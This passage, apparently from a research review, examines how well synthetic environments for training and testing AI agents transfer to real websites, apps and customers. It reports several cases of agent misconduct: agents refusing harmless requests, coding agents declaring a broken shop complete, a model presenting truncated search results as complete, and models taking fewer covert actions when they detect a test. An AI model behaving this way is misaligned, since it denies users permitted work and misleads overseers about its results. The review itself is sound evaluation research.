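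Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can either underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with people. They tested GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks from tau-bench, choosing three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States. The differences were much larger for some groups of tasks. Tasks that the agent never completed with the simulated customer had a 30.8% success rate with people, while tasks that it completed 60% of the time with the simulated customer had a 39.0% success rate with people.

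Task selection probably explains part of the first error, because each task had only five simulated runs and some will have failed all five by bad luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%. The agent completed about 68% of all retail tasks with the simulated customer, so a 60% rate that was due to luck would tend to rise towards that average.

Testing with a single simulated customer also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although one of those groups had only 22 participants.

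The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed simulated conversations and 45 failed conversations with people, and judged the agent solely responsible in 48.9% of the simulated ones and 24.5% of those with people. The customer caused most of the failures with people, for example through a misunderstanding or an unfinished request. A developer who studied only simulated failures would learn little about how to handle such customers. Participants in both studies were playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from them.

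The choice of simulated customer matters in a transfer study even if no people take part. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. This increase is more than twice the average held-out gain that Xi and colleagues found, so the experimenter has to use the same simulated customer before and after training.

### Interfaces that change

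A synthetic website stays the same until someone edits it, but real websites change all the time. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites. For 47% of them, the task was no longer possible or the recorded solution was out of date.

Researchers can't easily measure how such changes affect an agent by waiting for them to happen. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on changing websites, points out that they would have to repeat the experiment over a long period, during which the correct answers might also change. *WebPageBench* (2026) instead takes tasks on six mock websites, including a shop and a hotel-search site, and creates variants in which only a control on the page differs, much as Lv and colleagues changed one tool at a time.

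WebPageBench also removes brand names and familiar web addresses, so a model can't rely on memorised knowledge of well-known sites. This makes the test a better measure of how agents handle unfamiliar sites. But people will often use agents on well-known sites, where memorised knowledge helps until the site changes.

### Delays and partial failures

Real websites load slowly, show pop-ups and ask visitors to accept cookies. *WebForge* (2026) criticises WebArena, a widely used set of self-hosted websites, and other "sterile" environments for omitting these distractions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports similar omissions in its own benchmark, which also lacks personalised recommendations and connections to outside services.

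These interruptions seem to matter on live sites. Xue and colleagues tested six agents, and three of them took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed. The researchers attribute the extra steps mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups.

Silent failures are harder to handle than visible ones. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after an invalid action, so the agent has evidence that it must try something else. A real application may accept a click and do nothing, or show a confirmation for an order that did not go through. *Claim Laundering* (2026) reproduces this problem in a phone simulator. The decisive tap in each task fails silently 40% of the time, and the simulator still records 70% of those failures as successes, so the agent receives a false record of success after 28% of decisive taps.

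Those failure rates are deliberately high, but even rare failures add up over a long task. Training in an environment where every action works doesn't teach an agent to check for failures. Both agents in the sandbox study by Lv and colleagues did much worse when a tool returned nothing.

Developers can add many of these problems to a synthetic environment. WebForge inserts pop-ups and network delays, and *StressWeb* (2026) applies disturbances that researchers can repeat exactly. The customer-support simulation by Mehta and colleagues contains conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that stop at ten results without warning. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product. Its search returned ten, the earliest from 18 November, and the model reported them as the complete list.

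### Vague and impossible tasks

People sometimes ask for things that are unclear or can't be done, but developers usually remove such requests from their tests. Xue and colleagues excluded ambiguous tasks from their benchmark, along with websites that had strong protection against bots. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates shopping tasks for simulated shops. Its tasks involve filtering by a feature only if at least one product has it, and they never call for a product that is out of stock.

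RL gives developers another reason to remove impossible tasks. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Apple's models to operate phones, computers and websites. They attempted each candidate phone and desktop task eight times and kept the tasks that had both successes and failures, preferably about half of each. This leaves only tasks the model can learn from, but it also removes every impossible task unless the grader wrongly records a success.

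An agent trained only on solvable tasks never sees a case where it should stop and explain the problem. In the sandbox study by Lv and colleagues, the SFT agent trained this way almost never reported a fatal tool error.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of possible tasks but never recognises an impossible one. On a benchmark with only possible tasks, it would score 80%. If one in ten real requests is impossible, it would handle only 72% of them correctly, and it may invent a result for some of the rest.

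### Actions that cannot be undone

When an agent buys the wrong product in a synthetic environment, the experimenter can reset the shop, and the scoring often ignores how much harm the mistake would have done in real deployment. In WebShop, buying a product that nearly matches the request earns partial credit, while buying nothing earns none. To maximise its score, an uncertain agent should therefore always buy something, though many customers would prefer it to ask.

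*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on live websites, with 153 tasks across 144 sites that include making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Software intercepts the final request, such as the one that would place an order, before it reaches the company's server. When people carried out all 153 tasks to test this safeguard, it blocked every final request.

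The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Some agents refused harmless requests or stopped just before the final step. A test of reading and searching would reveal neither problem. But anti-bot systems also stopped many agents, so we can't tell from the low scores how much of the difficulty came from the action being permanent.

ClawBench also has limits. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that required a code sent to a phone, a payment they couldn't safely intercept or several irreversible steps. The benchmark measures whether an agent can reach the final step with the right details, but because nobody receives a wrong order, it can't measure how people and companies deal with mistakes.

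### Success that no automatic check captures

A benchmark can use real tasks and still define success too narrowly. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from existing software projects, but a patch succeeds if it passes automated tests. The projects' maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

In a March 2026 experiment, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the original bug.

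Maintainers do not always agree on which patches are good. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. The researchers therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that 100% meant doing as well as the human patches. After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but the models had no chance to, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't write acceptable patches.

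Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. In their experiment, the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 bugs and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

Strict grading is a bigger problem on web tasks. Xue and colleagues report figures from AgentRewardBench, which compares automatic and human judgements of the same attempts.

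| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success according to people | Success according to fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| VisualWebArena | Claude 3.7 | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 17.4% |

On VisualWebArena, which includes tasks that depend on images, rule-based grading reverses the ranking of the two models. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also says that rule-based web graders often reject successful attempts.

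In customer service, the automatic score had almost no relation to whether the customer thought the task had succeeded. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures and in about 67% of those it scored as successes. Both measures can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund. The automatic check can reject an acceptable alternative, and it gives the same kind of score to a completed request and a correct refusal.

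RL rewards whatever the automatic grader accepts, so training may raise the score more than it raises the quality of the work. Subtracting the score before training from the score after would partly cancel a fixed grading error, but not an error that grows during training.

### Live websites and sandboxed copies

The best-known fall in web agents' scores is between two benchmarks that both use live websites, so it does not come from moving from a sandbox to the live web. Reported success rates for several agents were around 90% on the first benchmark, WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator scored 61.3%, Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%, and the other four scored between 28% and 31%.

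But WebVoyager also uses live websites, so live websites alone evidently don't make a test demanding. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to WebVoyager's easier tasks and unreliable automatic grading. To check how easy the tasks were, they built a simple agent that could only search Google and open one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

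*WebChoreArena* (2025) comes closer to comparing live and sandboxed websites. It tested three models on tedious tasks in simulated websites and on 70 similar tasks on real ones.

| Success rate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated websites | 3.4% | 36.8% | 48.3% |
| Real websites | 5.7% | 24.3% | 31.4% |

The models ranked in the same order on the real tasks, but the two stronger ones lost about a third of their scores. GPT-5's lead over Gemini shrank from 11.5 to 7.1 points, and 7.1 points is only five of the 70 real tasks. The real tasks were not copies of the simulated ones, so scores may have dropped because the tasks were harder.

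ShopGym comes closer to real deployment by building a synthetic twin of a live shop. Coding agents explore the shop and write a description without brand or product names. Other agents then use the description to build a working shop with invented products for about $60. Success rates on the twins were close to those on the live shops, but 26.8% of matched runs had different outcomes.

Some of those differences would have occurred between two runs on the same website. The twins therefore seem more useful for estimating an agent's average performance than for predicting whether it will complete a particular task. The tasks involve finding products, using filters, adding items to a cart and looking up shop policies, so the close match may not extend to payments or complaints. Several of the researchers work for Shopify, which provides software for online shops.

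### When one model writes the environment, the tasks and the grader

Language models make environments easy to produce, but they can introduce errors that are hard to see in the scores. Suppose a model writes a shop's returns policy that allows 30 days from delivery, then misreads it as 30 days from the order when writing a task and its answer key. If the same model checks the task, it will probably miss the error, because the task and answer key match each other even though both contradict the policy.

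The error can also favour agents that resemble the author. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 10 have wrong answer keys because the author misread them. Agent A's mistakes are unrelated to the author's, while Agent B comes from the same model family as the author and misreads the same 10 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 sound tasks | 72 | 72 |
| Truly correct on the 10 faulty tasks | 8 | 0 |
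| Marked correct on the 10 faulty tasks | 0 | 10 |
| True score | 80% | 72% |
| Reported score | 72% | 82% |

Agent B is 8 points worse but appears to be 10 points better. Generating more tasks with the same model would make the scores more precise without correcting them. RL training in this environment would also reward the agent for learning the author's mistake.

Developers already use models for each of these jobs. Gao and colleagues use a coding agent to write some of their training websites, a second model to propose new desktop tasks and a model to judge whether attempts succeeded. Savadikar and colleagues found during development that coding agents sometimes declared a partly broken shop complete, so they check each shop with ordinary programs and a separate agent. GPT-5 judged all the runs in their comparison, including its own.

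Using different models for different jobs should help, but models from different companies can make the same errors. Zhou and colleagues found that all 31 of their simulated customers differed from people in broadly similar ways. If every available model is too polite, a second model may not detect this problem in the first one's customers.

Comparing a sample of the results with human judgements is a better check. ClawBench uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, and the same model scores highest on the benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues had people review its verdicts. The judge passed 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's own attempts, while people passed 34.6%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 6.5% and 8.5%. These results show little sign that the judge favoured its own attempts, but the comparison tests only the grading, because people wrote the tasks and the websites were real.

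Developers can also have people or ordinary software do some of the work. Experts wrote the tasks and scoring criteria for the simulation by Mehta and colleagues, though a model judges answers against those criteria. In WebPageBench, people wrote the tasks, and a program checks the website's record of events to decide whether an agent succeeded. These methods can still produce mistakes, but an agent is less likely to make the same ones.

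### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Synthetic environments contain many clues that they are tests, such as invented brands and unusually tidy data. WebPageBench gives its pages neutral names so that models can't recognise the original websites, but one of those names, "bench_hotel_search", could reveal that the page belongs to a benchmark.

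In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness changes behaviour: models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. A good score on such a test may therefore partly reflect that belief. This is probably a greater concern for tests of refusals and irreversible actions than for tests of whether an agent can find a product.

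### The case for synthetic environments

Synthetic environments remain useful because experimenters can repeat a test exactly, reset it after each attempt and know the correct outcome. An agent can also make thousands of mistakes during training without placing real orders or messaging real people. Live websites offer none of these advantages. Gao and colleagues train on local copies and generated websites partly to avoid network delays and bot detection, and they can run more than 200 desktop environments at once.

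A score on a live website may be impossible to reproduce. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), constant changes to websites make it hard to verify an agent's success and to compare runs. Xue and colleagues plan to replace tasks in Online-Mind2Web as they expire, which keeps the benchmark usable but means that later agents face a slightly different test. When Kapoor and colleagues ran 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web in 2025, the best agent scored 42.3%, below Operator's earlier 61.3%. Both the agents and the dates differed, and the scores alone can't separate their effects.

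Live tests also mix the agent's failures with the website's. If a shop blocks all automated visitors, even a perfect agent will fail. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) separates the two by running the same task on different shops and measuring how ready each shop is for agents.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live tests provide different kinds of evidence and can't replace each other. Comparing two models fairly requires matched conditions, which are easiest to create in a controlled environment. Experimenters can also add the missing difficulties back one at a time and measure the effect of each, which is rarely possible on a live website.

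For customer service, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the results with people change the ranking or the main conclusions, the developer knows not to rely on the simulation for those claims.

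## Does training in synthetic environments raise scores on real benchmarks?

Training in synthetic environments usually raises an agent's scores on outside benchmarks. In the studies that compare an agent with and without such training, overall gains range from about 2 to 10 points. The largest gain came from training on copies of the websites used in the test. The similarity between training and test is a likely reason for this larger gain, but none of the studies varied similarity while holding the amount of training constant.

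The agents range from a network with fewer than 10 million parameters to models with hundreds of billions, but most are open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The frontier systems of 2026 start from higher scores and may gain less.

The studies also use "real" to mean different things. Two test agents on live websites or apps. Others use WebShop, ALFWorld or WebArena, which are themselves simulations, and call them real only in contrast to a language model's imitation of them.

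### Training on copies of the test sites

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the step from synthetic to live websites. Microsoft researchers built copies of four websites that appear in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live sites. For each copy, people recorded themselves using the original, and a coding agent turned the recordings into a working site with its own database and invented records. People reviewed each copy, typically three to five times.

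A language model then wrote tasks for the copies, and GPT-5.4 attempted them. Automatic checks kept only the attempts that were correct, reasonably efficient, and paused for the user's permission where necessary. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on these attempts with SFT and tested it on the live sites. The control was the same model, given a little training on unrelated sites so that it could operate in the harness.

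| Live site | Control | With training on copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 5.0 |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 12.5 |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 13.5 |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 9.8 |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 10.0 |

The training removed between 33% and 40% of the control's failures on every site, a fairly even benefit. The percentages fit a test of about 150 tasks with one attempt at each, which would make the gain about 15 tasks. If the two sets of attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would then be about 4.7 percentage points. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

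The main weakness is that the control had less training. The second agent saw everything the control saw plus the trajectories from the copies, and extra trajectories from unrelated copies might have produced part of the gain. An agent that has practised on a copy of GitHub has also learned where GitHub keeps its filters and menus, which won't help on a site it has never seen. The experiment therefore supports the useful claim that a developer can prepare an agent for a known website without training on the live version, but it gives little evidence about unfamiliar websites.

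The finished 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model scores 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against 34.1% for its predecessor. But only about an eighth of its training data came from synthetic environments, and the base model, the teacher and the checks on the data also changed. Awadallah and colleagues credit the synthetic trajectories with part of the improvement, but the comparison can't show how much.

The results also cover transfer from live sites to synthetic ones. Fara-1.5's predecessor, which had trained only on the open web, solved 18.8% of tasks in six synthetic applications, including email and a calendar. Fara-1.5, which had trained in those applications, solved 71.8% of new tasks there. Training on public websites evidently did not prepare the predecessor for software that people use after logging in, although its older base model may explain some of the difference.

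#### Copies that contain only one task

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) copied mini-apps, the small programs for shopping, food delivery and public services that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. It built a separate environment for each training task. An existing agent first attempted the task in the real app. A code-writing model then used the screenshots and actions from that attempt, even if it failed, to build a small web application with only the functions the task needed. The model also wrote a program that checked the application's database and gave the reward.

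Cao and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RL in the synthetic environments and tested it on 149 new tasks in the live mini-apps, where people judged whether it succeeded. Its score rose from about 36.9% before RL to 42.3% afterwards. An agent trained with RL in the live apps instead scored 40.9%. Cao and colleagues report that synthetic training beat real training by a relative 3.27%, and they attribute the difference to noise in the live apps and their rewards.

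Those percentages correspond to 55, 63 and 61 successes on 149 tasks. A lead of two tasks is no evidence that synthetic training was better. The improvement over the untrained model is only eight tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, and its standard error would be nearly 6 points if the attempts were independent. The two RL agents also had different kinds of reward, because the live apps don't expose their databases, so a vision-language model had to judge the attempts.

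Equal scores would still be a useful result, because the synthetic apps responded about ten times faster and the researchers estimate that using them saved more than $28,000 in each pass through the training tasks.

### A language model in place of the environment

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in place of the environment, which avoids having to write working software, as copying a website requires. In the paper's system, DreamGym, the agent writes an action and the language model predicts what the environment would return. If the agent searches for a blue shirt, for example, the model reasons about the request and writes a plausible list of products. At the end, it classifies the agent's attempt as a success or failure.

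The simulator looks up similar past interactions to keep its predictions plausible. It also writes harder variations of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. Both features seem to help. Removing the simulator's reasoning lowered one version's WebShop score from 63.9% to 55.8%, and removing the new tasks lowered it to 57.3%.

Chen and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with two RL algorithms, GRPO and PPO. Each agent trained in the original environment, in the simulator alone, or in the simulator and then briefly in the original environment. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and algorithm.

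| Where the agent did its RL | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Simulator only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulator, then original | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Training only in the simulator came close to ordinary RL on WebShop, but it was worse in all six ALFWorld comparisons. Adding a short period of training in the original environment eliminated the average shortfall on ALFWorld and gave the best average in every column. The simulator therefore seems more useful as preparation for ordinary RL than as a complete replacement for it.

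The advantage on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on self-hosted websites, partly reflects how hard the original environment was to run. The researchers could operate only four servers, had to restart them by hand, and found that some attempts did not execute properly. A better-equipped laboratory might have got more from ordinary RL. The improvement of over 30% claimed in the abstract is relative. Later the paper describes success rates above 30%, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.

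#### How much real data did DreamGym use?

The agents trained only in the simulator had no RL in the original environment, and the results table lists their real data as zero. But the simulator itself was trained on real trajectories, with 3,600 from WebShop, 5,200 from ALFWorld and 4,800 from WebArena. At about ten steps each, the WebShop trajectories contain roughly 36,000 interactions, compared with 80,000 for ordinary RL, so the simulator reduced the real data needed by roughly half. It was still useful with less data, and 10,000 interactions were enough for an agent to pass 50% on WebShop.

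The final stage of training in the original environment has a similar problem. The text gives its size as 5,000 rollouts, but the table lists 5,000 individual interactions, which would be only about 500 rollouts. The table's unit better fits the claim that this stage used less than 10% of the real data, because 5,000 is about 6% of the 80,000 interactions in ordinary RL. Adding the simulator's WebShop data brings the total to about 41,000 interactions.

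#### What the lower bound assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem stating when an improvement in the simulator guarantees an improvement in the original environment. For one update to the agent, it has the form:

real improvement ≥ G − P − 2 × [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

- G is the gain estimated from the simulator.
- P is a penalty that grows with the size of the change to the agent's behaviour.
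- γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.
- R_max is the largest possible reward for one step.
- ε_R is the simulator's largest error in predicting a reward.
- ε_P is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the original environment give to what happens next.

The proof starts from a standard result about small updates, which guarantees an improvement of at least G − P inside the simulator. It then subtracts the largest possible error in the simulator's score for the old agent and the largest possible error in its score for the new one. These two errors produce the factor of 2.

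The theorem assumes that the simulator and the original have the same states and actions, and that the update changes the agent's behaviour only slightly in every state. PPO and GRPO encourage small changes but do not enforce that limit exactly. ε_R and ε_P are worst-case errors over all states and actions, so a simulator that is nearly always right can still have a large ε_R or ε_P.

With realistic numbers, the guarantee is very weak. Suppose γ is 0.95, R_max is 1, the predicted rewards are perfect and ε_P is only 0.01. The last term is then 2 × (2 × 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05²) = 15.2. An agent that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure can't improve by more than 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. For it to do so, ε_P would have to be below about 0.0007.

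In a text environment, ε_P could easily be close to 1. If WebShop always returns the same ten products for a search and the simulator invents ten others, their next-state distributions don't overlap. The invented list might be just as good for training, but under the theorem it counts as the largest possible error. The researchers argue that a simulator needs consistent consequences more than an exact copy of the original, and their experiments support that better than the theorem does. They also had GPT-4o rate 100 of the simulated trajectories on qualities such as consistency, but those ratings don't measure ε_R or ε_P.

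#### Transfer to other domains

Agents trained in simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than models trained with SFT on WebArena itself, and agents trained in WebArena did better on WebShop than models trained with SFT on WebShop. SFT was a weak baseline on WebArena, where it scored only 5.5% to 7.3%. Performance dropped sharply when agents moved from either web environment to ALFWorld's household tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that what the agents learn transfers between websites but not to such a different domain.

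Similarity could explain this pattern, because WebShop and WebArena both involve searching, clicking and reading product pages. But the comparison covers only three environments, and they differ in difficulty and subject as well as interface. Xi and colleagues also found that training on WebShop improved performance in BabyAI's grid world, so a large difference in interface doesn't always prevent transfer.

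### Do better environments transfer better?

Language models can generate hundreds of websites cheaply, but many don't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites in six domains, including banking and education. They averaged 12.4 defects each, such as a broken link, a missing button or a product with different prices on different pages. Only 48.6% of the tasks on these websites could be completed.

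They then used ordinary programs and language models to find and repair the defects. A task passed only if the checker could find a sequence of actions that completed it. After repair, 94.8% of the tasks were possible. To find out whether this helped training, they trained a small network with PPO and tested it, without further training, on three outside benchmarks: 180 WebArena tasks that don't depend on images, WebShop, and the toy web pages of MiniWoB++.

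| Training environments | WebArena tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Checked, reward only for success | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Checked, rewards for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The middle row is the best evidence for the effect of checking, because the last row also changes the reward. Checking alone added 7.6 points on WebShop and 9.6 on MiniWoB++. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena is small compared with the 95% intervals of about ±2.5 points around each score. Rewards for partial progress, such as filling in one field of a form correctly, added another 3.9 to 6.9 points.

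To see which defects mattered most, the researchers put individual kinds of defect back into repaired websites and trained the agent again. Defects that made a task impossible were less common than faulty content, such as placeholder text, but lowered the agent's success much more. On an impossible task, the agent gets no reward whatever it does, so it may learn to avoid correct actions. A developer with limited time should therefore check whether the tasks can be completed before checking whether the pages look right.

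The comparison shows that checked environments are better than unchecked ones, but it does not compare either with training on real websites. The agent was also very different from the others in this section. It had fewer than 10 million parameters, so it had to learn almost everything from the synthetic sites, and it only chose among actions that the software listed. A large language model already knows how a checkout page normally works, so broken pages might harm it less.

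#### Detail and realism

Mehta and colleagues' simulated computer-parts retailer is the strongest example of training in one carefully built environment. GLM 4.6 improved on all four outside tests after RL there, but the reason is unclear because the study had no simpler environment for comparison. Mehta and colleagues leave training a model on simplified versions of the same company to future work.

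The 6.8-point gain on Toolathlon is larger than the variation between test runs. The trained model scored 25.0%, 26.9% and 25.0% in three runs, and the standard deviation between the untrained model's runs was 2.2 points. The trained model also took more turns per task, 33.2 compared with 27.9 before training. Mehta and colleagues interpret the extra turns as more thorough work, which may be right, but the untrained model may also have cost less to run on the same test.

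Earlier work on robots in simulated homes compared the effects of scale and realism. In *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset*, Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find objects such as chairs, then tested them in 3D scans of real homes. Agents trained in 122 carefully designed synthetic homes did better than agents trained in 10,000 automatically generated ones. More scenes helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

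The comparison supports spending money on fewer, better environments, at least for navigation. But the agents were not language models, and the benefit they get from realistic rooms has no obvious equivalent in a text environment. Xi and colleagues' agents, for example, improved in several environments after training in TextCraft, a simple text game.

### Tests that come from the training pipeline

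A synthetic benchmark can exaggerate transfer if it comes from the same process as the training data. *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a pipeline that uses 150,000 live websites, but in which one language model writes the tasks, another attempts them and a third judges the attempts.

Adding the resulting trajectories to human demonstrations from two collections of web tasks improved generalisation to a wide range of websites by 156.3% for Mind2Web and 149.0% for WebLINX, compared with training on all the human data alone. These figures appear to be strong evidence of transfer to the real web.

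However, the test data for these two figures came from the same pipeline as the added training data. The test websites were new, but the agent with the added data had trained on tasks in the same style, with pages and actions in the same format, unlike the agent with only human data. Part of the gain therefore comes from training on data that resemble the test.

The percentages also depend on the starting score, so a gain of 149% could mean a rise from 4% to about 10% or from 30% to about 75%. On Mind2Web and WebLINX themselves, Trabucco and colleagues report gains of up to 89.5% and 122.1% in the share of individual actions that were correct, but only when human data were limited. They claim no comparable gain on the official test sets for agents trained with all the human data.

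It makes sense to let a model write tasks for obscure websites because people often don't know the sites. When people attempted the tasks, they could complete 89% of those written by the best model and only 54% of those written by people. But the same websites could have been used in a test that didn't depend on the pipeline, for instance with tasks written by people who know each site.

#### Synthetic copies of the evaluation tasks

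Cao and colleagues also built synthetic versions of their 149 evaluation tasks, using the same instructions, so that they could test the same three agents in both settings.

| Agent | Synthetic copies | Live mini-apps |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| RL in live apps | 44.3% | 40.9% |
| RL in synthetic apps | 49.0% | 42.3% |

The agents rank in the same order on the copies and on the live apps, so the copies may be useful for choosing between agents. But the copies make the benefit of synthetic training look larger. The gain over the untrained model is 10.1 points on the copies and 5.4 on the live apps. The lead over the agent trained in live apps is seven tasks on the copies and two on the live apps.

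The same exaggeration could affect a scaling trend, in which the researchers measure how the score rises as they add training environments. If they measure it only on the copies, they show that more synthetic training improves performance in similar synthetic apps. Some of that improvement will probably carry over to WeChat, but they would need to test in the live apps to find out whether scores rise at the same rate there.

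### Training in many synthetic environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes automatically generating more than 1,800 environments for training a general agent, each with its own tools, tasks and programs for checking answers. To isolate their effect, the company trained an SFT version of its model with RL on these synthetic tasks alone.

The model's scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, a customer-service test, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two benchmarks in which agents use tools connected to existing software. An earlier version of the model, whose RL covered only search and coding, did not show these improvements. This comparison is more informative than the score before training alone, because it suggests that not just any additional RL would have produced the gains. The search and coding environments were real, so the kind of interaction seems to have mattered more than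 whether the environment was synthetic.

The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Still, DeepSeek's model is far larger than those in most transfer studies, and the result is some of the best evidence that synthetic training works at that scale.

Breadth matters in testing as well as in training. *Agent-World* (2026), which also trains agents in synthesised environments, tests them on 23 benchmarks. If gains varied across those benchmarks as much as the gains from BabyAI training varied across Xi and colleagues' environments, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, 23 benchmarks would be enough to detect an average gain of about 6 points. With four benchmarks, the number Mehta and colleagues used, the average gain would have to be about 15 points to be detected. The advantage of using more benchmarks is probably smaller than this, because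 several often test the same skill, such as calling functions in the right format.

### Does interface similarity explain the gains?

The largest overall gain over an agent without synthetic training came from training on copies of four websites, where the training and test environments shared almost everything visible. But the ranking of the gains depends on the measure. An agent that already succeeds 90% of the time can't gain 20 points, so the next table also gives the share of the earlier model's failures that disappeared.

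| Trained in | Tested in | What they share | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of four websites | The same live websites | Site, layout and kind of task | 10.0 | 38% |
| Simulated computer-parts shop | τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service and tool calls | 7.4 | 24% |
| Simulated computer-parts shop | Toolathlon | Tool calls | 6.8 | 8% |
| Copies of WeChat mini-apps | Live WeChat mini-apps | Platform and visual design | 5.4 | 9% |

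The first three rows fit the idea that similarity helps, especially in the last column. The fourth does not, because the mini-apps closely resembled their originals and the gain was still small. The rows also differ in model, training method and amount of data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from the effects of these differences.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in their gains to how closely each benchmark resembles their synthetic websites. Compared with training in unchecked environments, their full method scored 16.5 points higher on MiniWoB++ and 14.2 higher on WebShop, which they consider structurally closer to those websites, but only 6.2 higher on WebArena. Relative to the score after unchecked training, however, the gains were 42%, 48% and 50%, so the least similar benchmark improved slightly more than the other two. WebArena may simply be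 harder for such a small network.

Mehta and colleagues found similar gains in points on τ²-Bench Retail and Toolathlon, although τ²-Bench Retail is much closer to their environment. They report that the Toolathlon gains were broadest in categories that share a structure with their environment, such as retrieving data in several steps. But their breakdown by category gives scores only for the trained model, which scored 37.8% on data analysis and finance and 8.3% on tasks in the note-taking application Notion. Without the scores from before training, the difference could be due to task difficulty as easily as to transfer.

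"Interface" may also be too narrow a term for what the training and test tasks must share. DeepSeek's synthetic tasks and its outside tests used different tools, but both required the agent to choose a tool, read the result and plan the next call. The sandbox study by Lv and colleagues also suggests this. Their RL agent coped well with a new domain when the tools fitted together as before, but badly when the order of the tools was reversed.

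Whether training tasks require the same procedure as the benchmark therefore explains more of the evidence than whether they look like it, though no study has compared the two directly on a real benchmark. A faithful copy is the safer choice for a developer who knows where the agent will be used. If the developer doesn't know, the DeepSeek result is a better guide than the results from website copies, because its training environments were not copies of the tests.

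## How should transfer from synthetic to real benchmarks be assessed?

Assessing transfer involves two separate questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether training in synthetic environments raises an agent's scores on real benchmarks, and the second is whether scores in synthetic environments predict scores on real ones. Answering the first requires a controlled training experiment, while answering the second requires running the same agents in both settings.

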